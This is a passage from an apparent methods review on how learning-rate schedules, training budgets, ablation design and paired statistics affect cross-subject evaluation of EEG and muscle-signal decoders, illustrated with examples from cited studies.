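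Warm-up can cause the opposite problem. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) describes fine-tuning a pretrained EEG network on about 230 trials from one person. Warm-up lasted six epochs, but the best validation epoch fell between 0 and 4, so the selected models had never trained at the learning rate given in the recipe. Lowering the rate and freezing more of the network improved the results substantially. Each model was trained and tested on the same person, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect on new people, but early stopping could select a model from the warm-up period in any evaluation.

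Reduce-on-plateau and early stopping both react when a score stops improving, so they are easy to set up badly together. If both have a patience of 10 epochs, the run ends just as the first learning-rate cut is due. With a patience of 5 for the cut and 15 for stopping, the network has 10 epochs to improve at the lower rate. The score that reduce-on-plateau monitors also affects the weights, because it determines the size of later steps. Monitoring the test person's score would therefore let that person's labels influence training as well as the choice of checkpoint.

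Retraining on all the data for a chosen number of epochs also requires choosing a learning-rate schedule. If the selected epoch is 40 in a first run with a 100-epoch cosine schedule, the second run can follow the same curve and stop at epoch 40, for a summed rate of 35, or compress the whole cosine into 40 epochs, for a summed rate of 20 and a final rate of zero. The second option is a new training schedule that nobody has validated, and 40 epochs may be the wrong length for it.

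Researchers can avoid these clashes in two simple ways. They can keep the learning rate constant and use early stopping, so that every checkpoint is trained at the same rate. Or they can fix the length of training in advance, let the schedule finish and use the last checkpoint. To choose between several lengths, they can run a complete schedule for each and compare the final models on validation people.

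Models trained for the same number of epochs may still be scored at different epochs. In *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026) trained EEG networks for 200 epochs and reported "no early stopping", but they scored each model at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which is a form of early stopping.

### More training people mean more updates per epoch

If N people each contribute m windows and the batch size is B, a run of E epochs has about

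k = E · N · m / B

updates. Doubling the number of people doubles the updates unless the number of epochs changes. An experiment that adds training people and keeps the epochs fixed therefore also trains for longer, and part of any improvement may come from the longer training.

In *EEG motor imagery decoding*, Wimpff, Gizzi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise imagined movements, first on data from one person and then on data from everyone except the test person. They used a linear warm-up and a cosine schedule, trained for a fixed length and tested the last checkpoint, averaging over five seeds. They said they did this to reduce oscillations in the loss and to avoid setting aside more data for validation.

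Wimpff and colleagues trained each within-subject model for 1,000 epochs. On BCI Competition IV-2a, the nine-person dataset described earlier, each cross-subject model had eight times as much training data, so they cut training to 125 epochs. Both settings give 288,000 trial presentations (288 trials × 1,000 epochs and 2,304 trials × 125 epochs), and therefore the same number of updates at the same batch size. On a second dataset, with 14 people, they cut training from 1,000 epochs to 77, which again keeps the number of updates almost equal.

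They also used 125 epochs for a five-person dataset with 28 to 224 training trials per person. But there the cross-subject model had about a fifth as many updates as the within-subject model for the person with the most training trials, and 2.4 times as many for the person with the fewest. Wimpff and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, made partly for consistency. Any comparison of within-subject and cross-subject accuracy on that dataset mixes a change of training data with a change of training length that differs from person to person.

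Comparisons with equal numbers of updates can also be unfair because, as with retraining on all the data, more data then means fewer passes over each trial, here 125 instead of 1,000. A study of how accuracy depends on the number of people should say whether it held epochs or updates fixed, or choose the length of training separately for each number of people.

Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates per epoch, so doubling the learning rate as well keeps t unchanged. *Do sEMG Foundation Models Improve Cross-Subject Generalisation?* (2026), a comparison of pretrained models for muscle signals, reports searching for each model's best learning rate at a batch size of 32, then scaling the rate in proportion to the batch size. This scaling rule comes from plain gradient descent and is less reliable for optimisers that rescale each step, such as AdamW, which that comparison used. Repeating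 a small search at the new batch size is safer.

### A larger training budget that changed the winner

A study of hand gestures shows how much the training budget can affect a conclusion. In *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) recognised around 50 gestures from surface electromyography (EMG), which records muscle activity through the skin. They used three public NinaPro databases, DB1 (27 people), DB2 (40 people) and DB5 (10 people). Their encoder, a network with 3.3 million weights, treats each electrode as a separate input with a known position on the forearm.

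For each test person, they trained the encoder on everyone else, adapted it with zero, one or three of that person's repetitions of each gesture, and tested it on other repetitions by the same person. They compared it with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple classifier of the kind clinics use for prostheses, fitted only to the test person's own calibration repetitions. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all gestures.

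Odeyemi and Zhang trained the encoder with a small and a large budget. The table gives macro-F1 after three calibration repetitions, with the scores from the study's main results in the last two columns.

| Database | Encoder, small budget | Encoder, large budget | LDA | Encoder, main results | LDA, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 0.677 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.827 | 0.593 |
| DB2 | 0.383 | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
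| DB5 | 0.468 | 0.647 | 0.830 | 0.586 | 0.802 |

On DB2, LDA scored 0.52 higher than the small-budget encoder and 0.085 lower than the large-budget one. Someone who ran only the small budget would have concluded that learning from other people was of little use on this database. More training raised the encoder's score on every database but changed which method scored higher only on DB2. With either budget, the encoder beat LDA on DB1 and lost to it on DB5.

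The large budget was a bundle of changes:

- training on other people lasted 50 epochs instead of 25
- it used 200,000 windows instead of 60,000
- calibration lasted 30 epochs instead of 15
- the calibration learning rate was 0.0003 instead of 0.0001.

The first two changes together multiply the number of windows processed by 6.7, and the last two multiply the summed learning rate during calibration by about six. The effect can only be attributed to the changes as a group. Separating their contributions would require further runs of the kind described in the next section.

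Two other results suggest that calibration may account for part of the effect. Without calibration, the DB1 encoder scored 0.081 with the small budget and 0.105 in the main results, a gain of 0.024, compared with a gain of 0.15 to 0.18 after three calibration repetitions. In a follow-up, *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget* (2026), Odeyemi and Zhang adapted identical trained encoders in different ways. Cutting the encoder's learning rate to a tenth during calibration, with the same repetitions and number of epochs, lowered macro-F1 after three repetitions from 0.830 to 0.741 on DB1, from 0.967 to 0.927 on DB2 and from 0.588 to 0.490 on DB5. These losses are far smaller than the 0.6 gap between the two budgets on DB2, so the calibration learning rate is unlikely to explain that gap by itself.

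Only the zero-repetition scores come from strictly held-out subjects, because after calibration the model has learned from the test person. In the main results, these scores were 0.105, 0.196 and 0.168 on the three databases, well above guessing but too low for a usable device. The reversal on DB2 concerns how well an encoder adapts to a new person, and the study doesn't compare the two budgets on DB2 without calibration.

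The large-budget scores in the budget comparison are also 0.024 to 0.061 higher than those in the main results. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, since the follow-up repeated the main runs and came within 0.003 on every database after three repetitions. LDA's scores also differ between the two sets of results, although its training is not random and it should give identical scores on identical data. The budget comparison probably used different test people or repetitions, but the study does not explain this. The difference between the encoder and LDA has the same sign in both sets of results, and the discrepancy is small compared with the change on DB2, so the reversal looks secure, although the exact margins look uncertain.

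### Conclusions that rested on the small budget

Odeyemi and Zhang tested which parts of the encoder mattered by removing them one at a time, but only with the small budget. The full encoder scored 0.677 on DB1. It scored 0.063 without attention between electrodes, 0.113 without its running normalisation of the signal and 0.142 without electrode positions. However, a network without one of these parts may only learn more slowly, and the DB2 results had already shown that a short run can make a good model look poor. Without runs at the large budget, it is unclear how much of each drop would remain after adequate training.

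The small budget also made it seem that the encoder needed pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled recordings. After one calibration repetition on DB1, the small-budget encoder scored 0.331, slightly below LDA's 0.363 in the main results. Odeyemi and Zhang had blamed the encoder's weakness with so little calibration on the lack of pretraining. With the large budget and still no pretraining, the encoder scored 0.524.

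They also tried two kinds of pretraining. The first trained the encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of the raw muscle signal, but the encoder did no better than predicting the average. The second used the signal's strength over short periods, which the encoder learned to predict. Neither clearly improved gesture recognition. The scores after one repetition were 0.344 and 0.309, compared with 0.331 without pretraining.

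According to the study's abstract, pretraining brings no benefit "once a supervised model was adequately trained". However, the pretraining experiments used the small budget. In those experiments, these two methods did not make up for the encoder's undertraining on DB1, where there was plenty of room for improvement. A benefit at the large budget therefore seems unlikely, but the study did not test for one.

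### Failed runs that looked like a shortage of people

Odeyemi and Zhang also asked how many people the encoder needs to be trained on. They always tested on the same five people from DB2, holding out one at a time, and trained each encoder on 39, 20, 9 or 5 of the other people in the database. In a first version, with a learning rate of 0.0004, accuracy appeared to fall steeply as the number of people used for training shrank, with a large drop at nine.

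Some of the runs behind those averages had collapsed, which means that the network predicted the same gesture for every window. At a rate of 0.00015, every run with nine people trained properly, and the picture changed:

| Training people | Lead over LDA (0.890) | Encoder macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | collapsed in all five runs |
| 9 | 0.069 | 0.959 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.973 |
| 39 | 0.081 | 0.971 |

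Averaging hides this kind of failure. If three of five runs score 0.96 and two collapse to nearly zero, the mean is 0.58, which looks like a moderate loss of accuracy although no run scored near it. Plotting each run's score would reveal the two groups. A collapsed run is also easy to recognise without test data, because the network predicts a single gesture even for its training windows.

Odeyemi and Zhang attribute the collapses to training on a smaller set with a one-cycle schedule designed for a larger one. The smaller number of updates may be the reason. If each person contributes the same number of windows, nine people give fewer than a quarter as many updates per epoch as 39, so the learning rate reaches its peak in fewer than a quarter as many steps. A longer warm-up might have helped as much as a lower peak, but Odeyemi and Zhang did not try one.

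The flat result also has limits. Scores of 0.96 to 0.97 leave little room for improvement from more training people, all of them were measured after three calibration repetitions, and there were only five test people. More training people might still matter a great deal for accuracy without calibration.

The same finding casts doubt on the comparison between LDA and the encoders on DB5. DB5 has ten people, so each encoder learned from nine, and the main runs used a learning rate of 0.0004, at which some nine-person runs on DB2 collapsed. The DB5 encoders clearly learned something, since they scored 0.586 on average, but a lower rate might have suited them better. LDA led by 0.216, which is a large gap for a change of learning rate to close, but nobody has yet run DB5 at 0.00015 to check.

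### The learning rate in fine-tuning pretrained models

Foundation models are large networks already trained on many recordings. Researchers usually fine-tune them, which means training them further on the new task. During fine-tuning, the learning rate also affects how much the network retains of what it learned before, because large steps can erase it. Recent work on these models includes some of the few experiments that change only the learning rate and test on unseen people.

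In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) first fine-tuned every pretrained model at a default learning rate of 0.00005. For five models they then tried 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.0001, and kept the rate with the lowest validation loss. Two of the three datasets in that comparison tested the models on people who were not in the training data. The scores are AUC for detecting Alzheimer's disease and accuracy for classifying four imagined movements.

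| Model | Alzheimer's, default rate | Alzheimer's, chosen rate | Movements, default rate | Movements, chosen rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.363 | 0.440 |
| LaBraM | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.309 | 0.319 |
| EEGPT | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| LUNA | 0.724 | 0.805 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| The team's own model | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.240 | 0.295 |

In four of the ten cases, the search kept the default rate. Of the other six, five improved and one got slightly worse, with changes from −0.019 to +0.148. The ranking of the five models did not change on either task. The evidence is weak because each score comes from one seed, and there were only four test people for Alzheimer's disease and two for movements. It does show that using a shared default rate can lower one model's score a lot and not affect another's.

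In a check on LUNA with five seeds, the pretrained model had a mean AUC for Alzheimer's disease of 0.763, 0.663 and 0.824 at learning rates of 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.0001, respectively. The same network with random initial weights stayed between 0.947 and 0.950. Pretraining therefore lowered the AUC at every rate tested, but the size of the drop ranged from 0.124 to 0.287.

The comparison also shows why using the same learning rate for both versions may not be fair. In their main experiments, Jeon and colleagues trained networks that started with random weights at ten times the rate used for pretrained ones. They argued that a shared low rate would undertrain the networks with random starting weights and make pretraining look better than it is. The precaution turned out not to matter for LUNA, but they could know this only after running both versions.

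*Brain4FMs*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers more models and datasets, comparing 17 pretrained models with different people for training, validation and testing. For each model and dataset, Shen and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and chose one by its validation score. They used a constant rate and early stopping with a patience of 5, so the schedule could not interfere with the stopping rule.

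The best learning rate varied widely between models and datasets. On a dataset of epileptic seizures, the chosen rate was 0.0001 for SppEEGNet, which has 138,000 weights, and 0.000001 for Brant, which has 196 million. Brant's best rate was ten times higher on another epilepsy dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that a single fixed rate would bias the comparison between models. However, their sensitivity analysis shows validation scores, so we can't tell from it how many points a model would lose on the test people with a poor rate.

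An odd result in *EMG-FM-BENCH*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), may have a similar cause. They trained pretrained models on 19 muscle-signal datasets for up to 50 epochs with early stopping. One model, MOMENT-B, averaged 52.2% when they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new output layer, but 46.8% when they trained all of it. The smaller MOMENT-S improved from 41.9% to 60.1% with full training. Either overfitting or too high a learning rate for the larger model would produce this pattern, and repeating the full training at a tenth of the rate would help to tell them apart. These averages do not come from the benchmark's tests on new users, but the larger model also scored lower after full training in those tests (28.1% against 39.0%).

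Experiments that change only the shape of the schedule and test on unseen people seem to be even rarer. The studies above either use one schedule throughout or change it along with other settings. So there is little direct evidence on which of cosine, one-cycle or a constant rate works best for new people, and a paper that credits a gain to its schedule needs to show its own comparison.

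## Designing an experiment that isolates one training choice

To test whether a cosine schedule gives better accuracy on new people than a constant learning rate, a researcher can train the same network both ways, keep everything else the same, and test both versions on the same held-out subjects. This comparison is called an ablation, and each version is one arm of the experiment. Keeping everything else the same is hard because training settings affect one another and the program sets many of them by default.

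A sound comparison takes seven steps:

1. Write down the claim, including the network, the dataset and the score. "A cosine schedule raises EEGNet's mean accuracy on held-out subjects in this dataset" is specific enough to test.
2. List every setting that differs between the arms, including defaults. Comparing the two saved configurations line by line is safer than relying on memory.
3. Remove every difference except the one in the claim.
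4. Decide whether the arms get equal epochs, equal updates or equal computing time.
5. Decide whether the other settings stay fixed or each arm gets its own tuning.
6. Use the same held-out people, validation people and seeds in both arms.
7. Fix the rule for judging the result before looking at any test score.

In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the effect of a training choice is the average, over seeds, of the difference in score between two runs that are alike in everything else. A study of new people also has to average over people:

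dᵢ = average over seeds s of [aᵢₛ(new) − aᵢₛ(old)], and D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here aᵢₛ is the accuracy on person i in the run with seed s, dᵢ is the effect for that person, and D is the estimated effect of the choice.

Some training choices can be compared without two full runs. To compare two stopping rules, a researcher can save every checkpoint from one run and apply both rules to the same set, provided that neither rule changes the learning rate. Any difference in score then comes from the rules alone. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* describes a similar design for changes made partway through training, in which a run splits into two copies that continue under different settings. For example, two runs that differ only in a learning-rate cut at epoch 50 can share the first 50 epochs.

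### Matching the training budget

Equal epochs and equal updates conflict when the arms use different batch sizes or amounts of data, as the previous section showed. Researchers can also match computing time, which equal updates don't guarantee. If one network takes twice as long per update as another, equal updates give it twice the computing time. Equal computing time is appropriate for testing what works best within a day on one graphics card, while a study of how a network learns from a given set of people should usually match updates or epochs, and a careful paper reports both.

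Two schedules can share all three and still differ in how far they let the weights move. Over 100 epochs, the learning rates in the previous section summed to 100 for the constant schedule and 50 for the cosine schedule. If the cosine arm does better, the peak rate may have been too high to hold for 100 epochs. A third arm with a constant rate at half the peak tests this, because its sum is also 50. If the cosine schedule does better than both constant arms, its shape is a more likely explanation.

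### Fixed settings or separate tuning

Keeping every other setting fixed shows the effect of changing one thing in an existing recipe, while tuning each arm separately shows which option is better when both have settings that suit them. In the schedule experiment, tuning separately means choosing each arm's peak learning rate from the same list of values, using the same validation people. Both arms need to try the same number of values, because an arm that tries ten has an advantage over one that tries two, whatever the schedule.

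*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) tested whether adapting a pretrained EEG network to new recordings improves it. The study compared networks using a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's output. With one fixed recipe for the probes, two ways of adapting the network appeared to gain 21.1 and 21.5 points. When the probes for the adapted and unadapted networks received the same tuning, the gains shrank to 2.4 and 3.1 points. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from a probe recipe that worked poorly for the unadapted network.

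Both figures are correct. The larger gain applies to anyone who has to use that fixed probe recipe, but few people do. A claim that adaptation improves the network should be based on the smaller gain.

### A 2 × 2 comparison of method and recipe

Papers often introduce a new network together with a new training recipe and compare the pair with an older network trained with its old recipe. Training both networks with both recipes shows how much each change contributes. The accuracies in this table are invented.

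| | Old recipe | New recipe | Gain from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| New network | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
| Gain from the network | 1 point | 3 points | |

Anyone who compared only 60% with 69% would credit the new network with all 9 points. But the new network adds only 1 point under the old recipe and 3 under the new one, or 2 on average. The new recipe adds 6 points with the old network and 8 with the new one, or 7 on average. Training the old network with the new recipe therefore gives 6 of the 9 points.

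The interaction measures how much more the new network gains from the new recipe than the old network does:

interaction = 69 − 61 − 66 + 60 = 2 points

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on a recommendation system, uses the same formula and gives every combination the same total training budget. An average effect can be misleading when the interaction is large. Someone choosing a network today would train it with the new recipe, so the relevant gain in the example is 3 points.

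Papers most often leave out the combination of the old network trained with the new recipe. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) includes the equivalent combination for a choice of training data. It trains three EEG networks on averages of four repeated recordings, as earlier papers had, and also on single recordings and on the mixture of both that worked best for the new model.

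An extra arm can also show how much of a gain comes from copying a good recipe. In *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement*, Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) asked a language model to improve a poor image classifier, with or without the record of a better one. In one comparison, the record raised the best accuracy by 26.51 points. Copying the better classifier's recipe unchanged, without a language model, accounted for 18.69 of those points, and the language model's own changes accounted for the other 7.82. On a second dataset, copying lowered accuracy by 2.95 points and the language model's changes added 59.21, so the split may not hold from one dataset to another.

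### Changing one thing at a time can miss interactions

In the 2 × 2 example, adding each change separately to the old network and old recipe produces gains of 1 and 6 points, which add up to 7. Removing each change separately from the finished system produces losses of 3 and 8 points, which add up to 11. The actual gain from both changes together is 9 points. Most published ablations remove parts from a finished system, so the measured effect of each part includes all of any benefit it shares with another. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which two components help only when combined, so adding either one alone shows no gain.

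Testing every combination avoids this, but the number of runs grows quickly. Five choices with two options each make 32 combinations, and leave-one-subject-out evaluation on 20 people would need 640 runs for a single seed. Fractional designs run only a balanced subset of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five design choices in small language models this way. It uses the 16 combinations in which an odd number of the new options is switched on, with two seeds for each.

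This half of the combinations is enough to separate all the single effects and pairwise interactions from one another, but each estimate also includes one interaction among three or four choices. Extra seeds can't remove that interaction, because it comes from the missing combinations and not from noise. This is often a reasonable risk for training recipes, but a surprising result is worth checking directly by running the omitted combinations.

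### Four versions of one ablation

An unintended difference between the arms of an experiment can outweigh the effect under study. In *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?*, Almarshad, Alamri and colleagues (2026) studied networks that read historical Arabic manuscripts. Team members built four versions of the same experiment, each comparing a network trained only on historical manuscripts with one trained on modern handwriting first. They scored the networks by character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct text, so lower is better.

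| Version | Historical only | Modern first | Change | Identified problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 42.81 | 57.33 | +14.52 | Learning rate five times lower in the modern-first arm |
| I2 | 45.86 | 28.22 | −17.64 | Starting network with undisclosed training data |
| I3 | 82.88 | 82.63 | −0.25 | None |
| I4 | 77.51 | 78.45 | +0.94 | None |

The estimated effects span 32 points and differ in sign. In I1, the historical-only network was trained on the manuscripts at a learning rate of 0.00005, and the modern-first network at 0.00001. The lower rate was meant to stop the second network forgetting what it had learned from modern handwriting, but it also means that the 14.52 points combine the effects of modern handwriting and a much lower learning rate.

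The fault was not visible in the statistics for I1. The 95% interval ran from 13.97 to 15.19 points, and two seeds agreed closely. The interval describes how the result would vary with a different sample of manuscript lines. Using more lines or more seeds would have made the misleading result look more certain without correcting it.

The result of I2 is harder to explain. Its starting network may already have been trained on the test manuscripts, but both arms started from that network, so this does not easily explain the difference between them. The modern-first arm had an extra stage of training, which may have helped. Neither I3 nor I4 showed an effect of modern handwriting, but both networks got about 80% of characters wrong and could not adapt their image-processing part, so they may have been unable to show one.

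Almarshad and colleagues then ran a fifth version with the same network, learning rate and three seeds in every arm. Each main arm had 1,200 updates of preliminary training followed by 3,000 updates on historical manuscripts. The error rate was 2.42 points higher when the preliminary training used modern handwriting than when it used extra passes over the historical manuscripts (95% interval 0.60 to 4.25). The interval is wide because, with three seeds, it extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual two.

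Even with equal budgets, the result depended on which data the control arm used for its 1,200 preliminary updates. Another control arm used historical lines that did not appear in later training. Preliminary training on modern handwriting was only 0.64 points worse than this arm, a difference too small to interpret without an uncertainty interval. Almarshad and colleagues did not use the arm without preliminary training as the main control because it had 3,000 updates in total instead of 4,200.

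The manuscripts have no writer identifiers, so these figures do not measure accuracy on new writers. The fault in I1 could occur as easily in a study of EEG or muscle signals, where researchers often lower the learning rate for a pretrained network and keep the old rate for the baseline. Almarshad and colleagues recommend that someone else rebuild the experiment independently, or that the paper state that nobody has done so. An easier first check is to print the learning rate of both arms at every epoch and compare them. Checking other settings the same way would reveal when several changed at once, as four did in Odeyemi and Zhang's larger training budget.

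### How small an effect 20 people can reveal

Once the arms differ in only one setting, the remaining question is whether the difference could be due to chance. Because both arms face the same people, what matters is how much the paired difference dᵢ varies from person to person. If its standard deviation is s, the standard error of the average over n people is

SE = s / √n

With s = 6 points and n = 20, the standard error is 1.3 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the average, so an observed difference smaller than about 2.7 points cannot be distinguished from zero.

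A true effect of exactly 2.7 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. An effect has an 80% chance of being detected when its true size is about 2.8 standard errors. The table keeps s at 6 points.

| People | Standard error | Smallest difference distinguishable from zero | True effect detected 80% of the time |
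|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

These are rounded rules of thumb. With nine people, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.3 instead of 2, which raises the smallest distinguishable difference from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Many claimed improvements on nine-person datasets are smaller than that. Before the main experiment, a researcher can estimate s from a pilot comparison on validation people and check whether the experiment could settle the question.

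Measuring an interaction takes far more people than measuring an average gain. Suppose the gain from the new network in the 2 × 2 example has a standard deviation of 6 points between people under each recipe, independently. With 20 people, the standard error is 0.9 points for the average gain and 1.9 points for the interaction. The invented interaction of 2 points would be indistinguishable from noise, and measuring it as precisely as the average gain would take four times as many people.

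A paired test can detect a difference between two training choices even when their 95% intervals overlap. *Transfer Learning from ImageNet for MEG-Based Decoding of Imagined Speech* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a network on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The network had to tell imagined speech from silence in 21 people, each held out in turn. Fine-tuning part of the network gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 77.5% ± 1.3 points (95% interval), and fine-tuning all of it gave 74.8% ± 1.7 points. The intervals overlap slightly, but partial fine-tuning did better in a paired test (p < 0.05). This comparison doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would do as well with its own learning rate.

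### What more seeds can and cannot do

The person-to-person variation of 6 points has two sources. The choice may help some people more than others, and each score also varies randomly between training runs. Suppose the first source has a standard deviation of 5 points and the second 3.3, which combine to about 6. Averaging five seeds per person reduces the second to 1.5 points, and the standard error for 20 people falls from 1.34 to 1.17. More seeds could not bring it below 1.12. Recruiting 20 more people and running one seed for each of the 40 would reduce it to 0.95, with fewer than half as many training runs.

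This calculation assumes a separate training run for each test person, as in leave-one-subject-out evaluation. If one model is tested on all 20 people, a lucky run can raise all 20 scores together. Adding people does not average out that luck, so the experiment needs several seeds.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running ablations with the same seeds and test conditions as the main result, and giving an interval for each component. An ablation run once is hard to compare with a main result averaged over five seeds, because the single run may have been lucky or unlucky.

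### Overlapping folds and defensible tests

The standard error formula treats the differences dᵢ as independent, but leave-one-subject-out models are trained on nearly the same people. In a study of 20 people, if one person's unusual recordings disrupt training with the cosine schedule, they affect 19 of the 20 models and can lower all 19 scores together. The formula ignores this dependence, so it tends to understate the uncertainty in the result.

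A defensible analysis first averages over seeds within each person. *Reference Coordinates, Output Perturbations, and Information Loss in EEG Decoding* (2026) follows this order for datasets of 10 and 21 people, then uses two common methods:

- A bootstrap over people draws n people at random from the n in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.
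- A sign-flip test asks how surprising the result would be if the choice made no difference, in which case each dᵢ would be as likely to be negative as positive. It flips the signs in every possible pattern, or in a large random sample of patterns, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

A study of five people is too small for a sign-flip test, or any test like it, to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if all five improve. Five people give only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

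Both methods account for the choice of test people, but not fully for the choice of training people. Nadeau and Bengio's correction, designed for repeated random splits, widens the interval to account for overlapping training sets. It replaces 1/n in the variance with 1/n plus the ratio of test to training data. For leave-one-subject-out evaluation on 20 people, this gives 1/20 + 1/19, which raises the standard error in the example from 1.3 to 1.9 points and the smallest distinguishable difference from 2.7 to 3.8. The correction is only a rough guide here because leave-one-subject-out folds are not random splits, but a result that still holds after applying it is more convincing.

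The correction changed one conclusion in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*. Adapting all of a network's weights had an advantage of 9.8 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 17.6 before the correction and from −3.0 to 22.6 after it, which includes zero. The study also repeated part of its analysis with the people divided differently, and 13 of 16 verdicts stayed the same. Repeating the whole comparison on a second dataset is better still, because the two results then share no training people.

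### What one held-out person can support

Testing on every person takes time, so researchers sometimes compare training choices on just one. In *NEUROTOKEN*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) used EEG to identify which of two speakers a person was listening to. They compared eight variants of their model and its training on one person, S1, using one seed and about 1,800 five-second segments. For one of the scores, they reconstructed the loudness pattern of the attended speech and matched it to the two voices. That score ranged from 55.9% to 59.5% across the variants, where guessing gives 50%.

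The ranking is uncertain even for S1. If the 1,800 segments were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, but the true error is probably larger because neighbouring segments resemble each other. The baseline's leads of 0.9 points over one variant and 1.5 over another could easily be due to chance, even before accounting for variation between random seeds.

Alavi and Williamson gave three reasons for using one person, S1. Their eight comparisons took about 8 hours of computing, while running every variant on all 16 people with five folds each would have taken about 640. They considered S1 typical of the dataset. They also argued that they could attribute each difference on S1 to one named choice, because variation between people didn't blur it.

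The last argument is the weakest. Several variants changed more than one setting, and two were trained on some of S1's recordings, so S1 was not a held-out subject for them. Looking at one person also hides the variation between people, which still affects the result. If the effect varies between people by 6 points, the effect on one person can easily be 10 points from the average.

When Alavi and Williamson retrained the baseline with S16 held out instead of S1, the speech-matching score was almost the same, at 59.6%. But the score for detecting whether the person was attending to the left or the right was 85.3% for S16 and 61.8% for S1, so a study of that score would have produced very different results with S16 as the only test person. The similar speech-matching scores support the claim that the baseline reaches about 60% on this dataset. Nobody ran the other seven variants on S16, so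 they might rank differently for that person.

Eight unsuccessful variants on one person are weak evidence for Alavi and Williamson's conclusion that 60% is near the limit for any decoder of this type.

Testing on one person can still reveal failures. In the last variant, the left-or-right score fell to chance (50.1%), which is worth investigating whoever the test person is. One person's results can also disprove a claim that a choice helps everybody. To estimate an average effect, a compromise is to drop the variants that clearly fail and compare the best remaining one with the baseline on everyone. Running both on 16 people would take 32 hours at about an hour per run. S1 should not count towards the final score, because that person's results helped to choose the variant.

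### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A researcher who sees the results first can nearly always find some score, subgroup or test that favours the new choice. Writing down beforehand how the choice will be judged prevents this. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images. They registered four outside benchmarks, the scoring methods and the grounds for excluding questions before testing any fine-tuned model on those benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on part of one benchmark and fell by 3.3 points on another. Because they had registered both, they could not report only the gain.

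The rule also has to cover an interval that includes zero. In that case the experiment has not shown a gain, which is different from showing that the new choice is no worse. Showing that it is no worse requires a margin, the largest loss that the researcher is willing to accept.

In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) used margins to decide whether a complicated ultrasound classifier was worth keeping. They trained it and several simpler versions with the same ten seeds and calculated a 90% interval for each paired difference. For macro-F1, the margin was a drop of 0.01, so a simpler model passed if its whole interval lay above −0.01 and was inferior if its whole interval lay below −0.01. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive. They also compared the models' loss after using separate data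 to correct their confidence. Lower loss is better, so a simpler model passed if its whole interval for loss lay below +0.02.

| Simpler model and score | Difference from the full model | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced version, macro-F1 | −0.0055 | −0.0145 to 0.0036 | Inconclusive |
| Reduced version, loss | +0.0057 | −0.0072 to 0.0186 | Pass |
| Simple version, macro-F1, other dataset | +0.0107 | −0.0129 to 0.0342 | Inconclusive |

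All three intervals include zero. The reduced version's macro-F1 results are consistent with a small gain but also with a drop of more than 0.01, so the experiment shows neither that the extra components help nor that removing them is harmless. The interval for its loss stays within the margin, so on that measure the reduced version is no worse by the agreed standard. The simple version scored higher than the full model on average but did not meet the standard, because its interval was too wide to rule out a drop of more than 0.01.

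Song and colleagues fixed these rules before they looked at the results from the other dataset, which made it a fairer test. Their intervals account only for variation between random seeds. The images had no patient identifiers, so the training and test sets may contain images of the same patient, and the conclusions may not hold for new patients.

The same rules work for held-out subjects if the interval is calculated from differences between people. For the schedule experiment, a researcher might write: "Cosine is better if the 95% interval lies entirely above zero. It is no worse if the 90% interval lies entirely above −2 points. Otherwise the comparison is undecided." With 20 people and a person-to-person variation of 6 points, the 90% interval extends 2.3 points either side of the average, so cosine would have to score at least 0.3 points higher to count as no worse. If the two schedules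 were equally good, the study would need about 56 people for an 80% chance of showing that cosine is no worse.

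## What happens when the test people decide the stopping point or the settings

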